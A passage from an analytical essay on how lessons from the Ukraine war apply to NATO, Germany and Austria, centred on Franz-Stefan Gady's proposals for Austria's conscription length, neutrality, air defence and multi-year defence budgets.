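| Small units have cheap precision weapons | Yes | Russia and others are acquiring them in large numbers | Loitering munitions in every combat formation; cheaper air defence; dispersed depots and workshops |

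The case for AI-supported software is strong. Ukraine's Avengers program detects and classifies up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, and Sweijs and colleagues report that such tools have cut the time needed for an artillery strike from more than 20 minutes to one minute. European armies have nothing comparable to Ukraine's Delta. NATO has bought Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, for its higher headquarters. That fills a gap but makes the alliance depend on one foreign company. Ukraine experienced this risk when the owner of Starlink, the satellite internet service, restricted its use in Ukrainian attacks.

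Ukraine's air defence lessons apply to NATO mainly because of cost. On one day in July 2025, Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles. A long-range drone costs 30,000 to 80,000 dollars by the study's estimate, so the drones cost at most about 58 million dollars. A Patriot interceptor costs at least 4 million, so firing one at each drone would cost at least 2.9 billion. Firing three interceptor drones at each drone, at 5,000 dollars apiece, would cost about 11 million. NATO would still need Patriots for ballistic missiles.

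Air power is the largest uncertainty. NATO armies have long expected their air forces to suppress enemy air defences and then attack depots, headquarters and reserves far behind the front. Neither side has managed this in Ukraine. If NATO could do it, Russian drone crews would lose some of their supplies and commanders, and the deadly zone along the front might become easier to cross. Sweijs and colleagues still expect dense drone use to persist, because the drones are cheap and spread among many small units.

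How European armies would fight depends heavily on American support. In *A European Way of War Without the United States*, Stewart (2026), a land warfare specialist at the IISS, imagines a Russian attack that Europe must face without American forces, intelligence or air defence. Stewart chose an extreme case and assumed that Europe would fight with the forces it has today. European air forces would then need longer to wear down Russia's air defences, and their control of the air would probably be local and sporadic. Armies would have to time their movements for short periods of air support, and the fighting would become more attritional. Europe has only hundreds of long-range precision missiles, so it could not keep up attacks deep behind the front for long.

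The less NATO can rely on American air power, the more a European war would resemble the war in Ukraine, and the more of that war's lessons would apply. German planners who reject a lesson because NATO will control the air are predicting what the United States will do, as well as how technology will perform.

Stewart also expects jamming to leave European units with only intermittent communications. That is a problem for the strike networks Germany is testing, which work best with a constant flow of data. Trials should include hours without a connection, and junior commanders need the authority to act when communications fail.

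### Germany's role with less American support

The argument of *German Military Power Needs to Go It Alone*, a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy, can't safely be attributed to Gady, though it is easy to confuse with his advice on Germany and NATO. CNAS, where he is an adjunct fellow, carries the article's opening on its website without naming an author.

The article responds to Chancellor Friedrich Merz's promise that Germany will field the strongest conventional army in Europe. In private, some French and Polish officials ask whether such an army would end Europe's dependence on the United States or merely replace one dominant power with another. Others fear a return to rival national armies. The article argues that NATO needs a powerful German military because Germany has the continent's largest economy and the most money to spend.

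That explains why Germany should rearm, but it does not remove the French and Polish worry, since an army can be both necessary and too dominant. In *Europe's Next Hegemon*, Fix (2026) addresses this worry more directly, arguing that German power could breed mistrust and rivalry unless Europe integrates its defence industries and builds joint military structures. Integration would make it harder for Germany to act alone, but it could also slow decisions in a crisis, because allies would have to agree before shared units could move. There is still time to work this out, since according to War on the Rocks, the Bundeswehr is not expected under the strategy to become Europe's strongest conventional army until 2039.

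Gady's own recommendations are more general. He calls for a culture of deterrence and a broad mix of weapons, but doesn't specify how large the Bundeswehr should be or which ally should take over which American task. Berni notes that Gady derives what he demands of European forces from how warfare is changing.

Stewart gives a reason to answer the question about American tasks first. In several categories, European NATO members already have at least as many weapons as Russia. They would most miss the American satellites, intelligence analysts, communications and experienced headquarters that let forces from many countries fight together. If that is right, a German-led headquarters that could command Polish, Dutch and French units in a campaign would help more than another German tank battalion.

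## What Gady wants Austria to change

Gady is more specific about his own country, where he is a reserve officer. In September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he and Gustav Gressel, another Austrian military analyst, published proposals for rebuilding the Bundesheer, the armed forces of neutral Austria. They wanted the army to close its gaps in reconnaissance, armed drones, air defence and precision weapons, and to improve its digital communications and electronic warfare. They also called for personnel reform, a reorganised force and command structure, and budgets fixed for several years.

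The equipment on this list works only as a set. FPV drones, for example, fly for 10 to 15 minutes, so it makes little sense to launch one before somebody has found a target. Lieutenant Colonel Hartmuth Ziegler of the army's training school makes this point in *Drohnen als zusätzlicher Player am Gefechtsfeld*, a 2025 publication by the Austrian defence ministry. The drone's crew also needs a working link to whoever found the target.

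Advice about particular weapons can go out of date quickly. Large armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar were famous in 2022, but Ziegler writes that air defences in Ukraine often destroyed them within minutes. An army that had taken "armed drones" to mean Bayraktars and bought them would have made an expensive mistake. The proposals on personnel, command and budgets were less likely to go out of date in this way.

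### Why buying equipment is not enough

Gady thinks military strength depends above all on how well soldiers are trained. In Doringer's *Between Peace and the Front Lines*, a 2026 interview, he gives the example of Russia, which lost its best-trained troops in the first weeks of the invasion and has never made up for them on the ground, even though it now produces millions of drones a year and three or four times as many missiles as before.

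In March 2014 five Bundesheer soldiers went to France to learn to fly a reconnaissance drone called Tracker, which the army had bought for a year or two of trials. The drone was far more durable than expected. But by autumn 2023, when the army decided to introduce small drones for its combat units, only four of its 17 Tracker operators still held a valid licence. Ten ordinary commercial drones arrived for training in January 2024.

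New equipment can make training harder. Austria's four brigades are specialising and will use different vehicles, so the army school can no longer train every future commander on the vehicle they will use. It has to teach general methods and leave vehicle-specific training to the brigades, which need time and instructors for it.

In November 2025 the newspaper Der Standard interviewed Gady together with Klaudia Tanner, the defence minister, who belongs to the conservative ÖVP. According to Vindobona's *Austria's Defense Evolves* (2025), Gady judged the Bundesheer by three measures:

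| Measure | What it covers | Gady's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the army's equipment allows it to do | Well on track |
| Capacity | How many people and how much equipment it has | The biggest challenge |
| Operational readiness | Whether its units could fight now | Critical; needs more exercises |

In the same interview Gady said years of neglect had left the Bundesheer "clinically dead", but added that the Aufbauplan 2032+, Austria's long-term plan to rebuild the force, was reviving it. He said the army would take a long time to become mobile again. Tanner agreed, and said that purchases and personnel decisions were going to plan. The purchases include helicopters, Pandur armoured vehicles and modernised tanks and artillery.

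The Bundesheer's 2026 air defence plan calls for 36 supersonic fighters, of which only about 24 would be ready at any time because of maintenance. During a war, six of those would be in the air while the others were waiting on the ground, preparing to take over or recovering from a flight. At the same rates, Austria's current 15 Eurofighters would provide ten ready aircraft, with two or three in the air.

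### Six months, nine or twelve

Austria's conscripts serve for six months. Drawing on the war in Ukraine, Gady told Der Standard that they need at least ten months, and ideally twelve, to go beyond minimum training and learn combined arms warfare.

Soldiers have to learn in sequence. Recruits must be able to shoot, give first aid and move as a squad before a platoon exercise is useful, and the platoon must function before it can practise with tanks, artillery and engineers. They now also have to learn drone defence. Because conscripts serve for six months, many go home around the time their unit could begin training with these other forces, and the next intake starts again with basic skills.

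Longer service also increases the number of conscripts in uniform at any time. If 13,875 started each year, that number would be about 6,900 with six months of service and 13,875 with twelve. The table uses the same calculation for the other models, leaving out soldiers called back for exercises.

| Model | Months served in a row | Later compulsory exercises | Conscripts in uniform at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
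| Present law | 6 | None | 6,900 |
| Reform, militia route | 7 | 60 days | 8,100 |
| Reform, short-term soldier route | 9 | None | 10,400 |
| Expert commission | 8 | 2 months | 9,250 |
| Gady | 10 to 12 | Not specified | 11,600 to 13,900 |

The government agreed on its reform in July 2026. According to APA-OTS's *Wehr- und Zivildienstreform passieren Landesverteidigungsausschuss* (2026), a report by parliament's press service, basic service stays at six months. Conscripts then serve either three more months as short-term soldiers or one more month, followed later by 60 days of militia exercises. The army assigns them according to aptitude. The bill passed the defence committee on 1 December with votes from the three governing parties and the right-wing FPÖ. The National Council, the lower house, is due to vote on 9 December. The ÖVP expects the change to take effect in January 2027, according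 to its statement in APA-OTS's *Gödl* (2026).

The total of nine months is below both Gady's minimum and the ten months that the government's own commission recommended, according to Heute's *Warnung an Regierung* (2026). Harald Vodosek, who became chief of the general staff in September, nevertheless calls "6 plus 3" the maximum gain in Heute's *Neuer Generalstabschef* (2026), by which he may mean the most that was politically possible. Tanner called the compromise an extremely difficult birth in an interview reported in UnserTirol24's *„Äußerst schwere Geburt* (2026).

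Gady named his figure eight months before the compromise, so he was not judging the reform itself. The return of compulsory militia exercises addresses his complaint about readiness, because reservists lose skills they don't practise. Conscripts on the longer route will serve nine months in a row, one month short of his minimum. How the army uses that time matters as much as its length, since conscripts who spent the three extra months on guard duty would not learn to fight alongside tanks.

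The reform also tries to keep up the number of recruits. Civilian service, which Austrians may choose instead of the army, would lengthen to eleven months if fewer than 13,875 people a year started military service. This part needs a two-thirds majority, which the Greens agreed to supply in return for better pay for those doing civilian service, according to trend's *Grüne machen Weg für Wehr- und Zivildienstreform frei* (2026). Conscripts' pay will rise to at least 1,000 euros a month.

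### Would neutrality keep Austria out of a war?

Austria accepted permanent neutrality in 1955 in exchange for Soviet withdrawal after ten years of occupation. It joins no military alliance and allows no foreign bases. About 75 per cent of Austrians support neutrality, according to Vindobona. Tanner told Der Standard that it was the "strongest argument" for keeping the peace.

Gady replied that if Russia attacked NATO's eastern flank, Austria would be an attractive target because it is not part of the alliance's air defences. He developed the idea in *Überfall* ("Invasion"), a short book published in May 2026. In the book's scenario, which Geets (2026) summarises in *Kriegsszenario in Österreich*, Russia attacks the Baltic states in early 2029. It also strikes the Brenner motorway, the Danube bridges at Linz and Vienna and the Karawanken tunnel, because NATO's supply routes cross Austria.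 Hundreds of Russian sleeper agents attack infrastructure and Austrian soldiers.

Gady told Doringer that refusing to let the convoys through would isolate Austria, which depends entirely on its neighbours for its military security. He also expects Russia to strike before the first large convoys arrive, in which case a refusal would protect Austria only if Moscow believed Austria would keep to it.

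But Gady expects the same early strikes on Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovenia, which all belong to NATO. Joining NATO would therefore not stop Austria from being a target, since its roads and tunnels would be in the same place. The case for closer integration has to rest on making an attack less likely or easier to repel. Tanner's argument is more convincing for a war in which neither side needs Austrian territory.

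Whether Russia would start such a war is also disputed. theoderich (2026), in *Medienberichte 2026*, a collection of press reports on a military forum, reproduces an editorial from Die Presse that asks why a Russia already overstretched in Ukraine would take on half of Europe. Gady answers that a ceasefire would give Russia a few years to retrain, and that it could seize a small part of the Baltic states and threaten to use tactical nuclear weapons if NATO tried to take it back. The editorial favours preparing for the possibility. It also mentions that Gady advises the Bundesheer, which the book portrays rather favourably, unlike the politicians. The army would benefit if voters believed the scenario, though that doesn't make it wrong.

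In the interview with Tanner, Gady also asked Austria to clarify its role under Article 42(7) of the EU Treaty, a more modest step than joining NATO. The article obliges member states to give all the aid in their power to a member that suffers an armed attack, but a clause that protects neutral states leaves the "special character" of some members' defence policies untouched. Austria takes this to mean that it can choose how to help, such as through diplomacy, humanitarian goods or logistics.

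So Austria can expect help without having decided what help it would give. If the government decided in advance whether allied convoys could cross the country, the army would know which bridges and railway lines it might have to guard, and neighbours could plan their routes.

The EU has made little progress on this. Cyprus, which is also outside NATO, pressed for a debate after a drone attack on the island in March 2026, and in May EU diplomats rehearsed their response to an attack on a member state. According to a Financial Times report in theoderich's collection, they had published no results by the end of that month, and Ireland, which took over the EU presidency in July, had signalled little interest in continuing. Austria could still settle its own position without waiting for the others. Gady repeated his warning about Russian attacks in a television debate on 18 October.

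### Air defence that arrives in the 2030s

The defence ministry accepts much of Gady's description of the danger. The Bundesheer admits in its plan that the air force cannot fully defend the country today with either its Eurofighters or its ground-based weapons. For decades, the air force's job was to watch the airspace and protect particular areas for limited periods.

But the ministry argues that a neutral state cannot rely on others to protect its airspace and so needs a complete system of its own. Besides the 36 fighters, the plan includes 12 lighter jets, guns and drone defences for targets within five kilometres, and missiles for targets up to 15 kilometres away, up to 50 kilometres away, and farther. Even this system needs help from neighbouring countries, including radar data, because Austria is small and warning times are short.

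Austria has also decided to join Sky Shield, a German-led initiative for European countries to buy air defence systems together. Joint buying does not by itself put Austrian airspace under NATO's protection. When Vindobona reported on the interview in November 2025, politicians were still arguing about the details and whether the scheme was compatible with Austria's neutrality. The 2026 plan lists a battalion with long-range missiles among the units the army has yet to set up.

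The ministry aims to have all this in place by the mid-2030s, but Gady's scenario begins in 2029. If he is right about the date, Austria would have to protect its tunnels and bridges mainly with what it can buy, train and disperse in the next two years.

Austria was late to start on cheap drone defence, the obvious first step. Volker Reifenberger, the FPÖ's defence spokesman, told parliament in November 2025 that the Bundesheer had only two electronic systems for taking over hostile drones, both still on trial, and no interceptor drones or net-firing weapons. It had ordered Skyranger, a mobile air defence gun, which is hard to use over a city in peacetime because falling ammunition and drones could hurt people below. Reifenberger (2025) also objected that Sky Shield's expensive missiles are unsuitable for most drones. He is an opposition politician attacking a government project, but the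 price of a Patriot shows that the cost problem is real.

The air defence plan now includes two batteries to protect especially important sites from drones, an air defence battery for each brigade, and equipment for land forces to detect and stop drones. In Heute's *Wehrdienst, Kampfjets* (2026), Vodosek discusses spending billions on drone defence. Officials had also not finished deciding who does what. According to the interior ministry's magazine, BMI, in May 2026 they were still drafting a drone defence strategy for the whole government.

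### Money for more than one year

The call for multi-year defence budgets has had a better reception. In late 2022 parliament passed a law that sets out defence funding years ahead, and the Aufbauplan relies on the largest defence budget in Austria's history. But a later parliament can change the law, and coalition partners can still argue over each budget. In spring 2026 the ÖVP and the Social Democrats disagreed about defence spending and how to replace the Eurofighter, according to an ORF report in theoderich's collection.

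The fighter jets will compete for money with the exercises and instructors that Gady considers more urgent. A jet contract binds the state for years, whereas a minister who needs savings can quickly cancel an exercise. Improving readiness would require a multi-year budget that protects training hours, fuel and practice ammunition as firmly as the aircraft.
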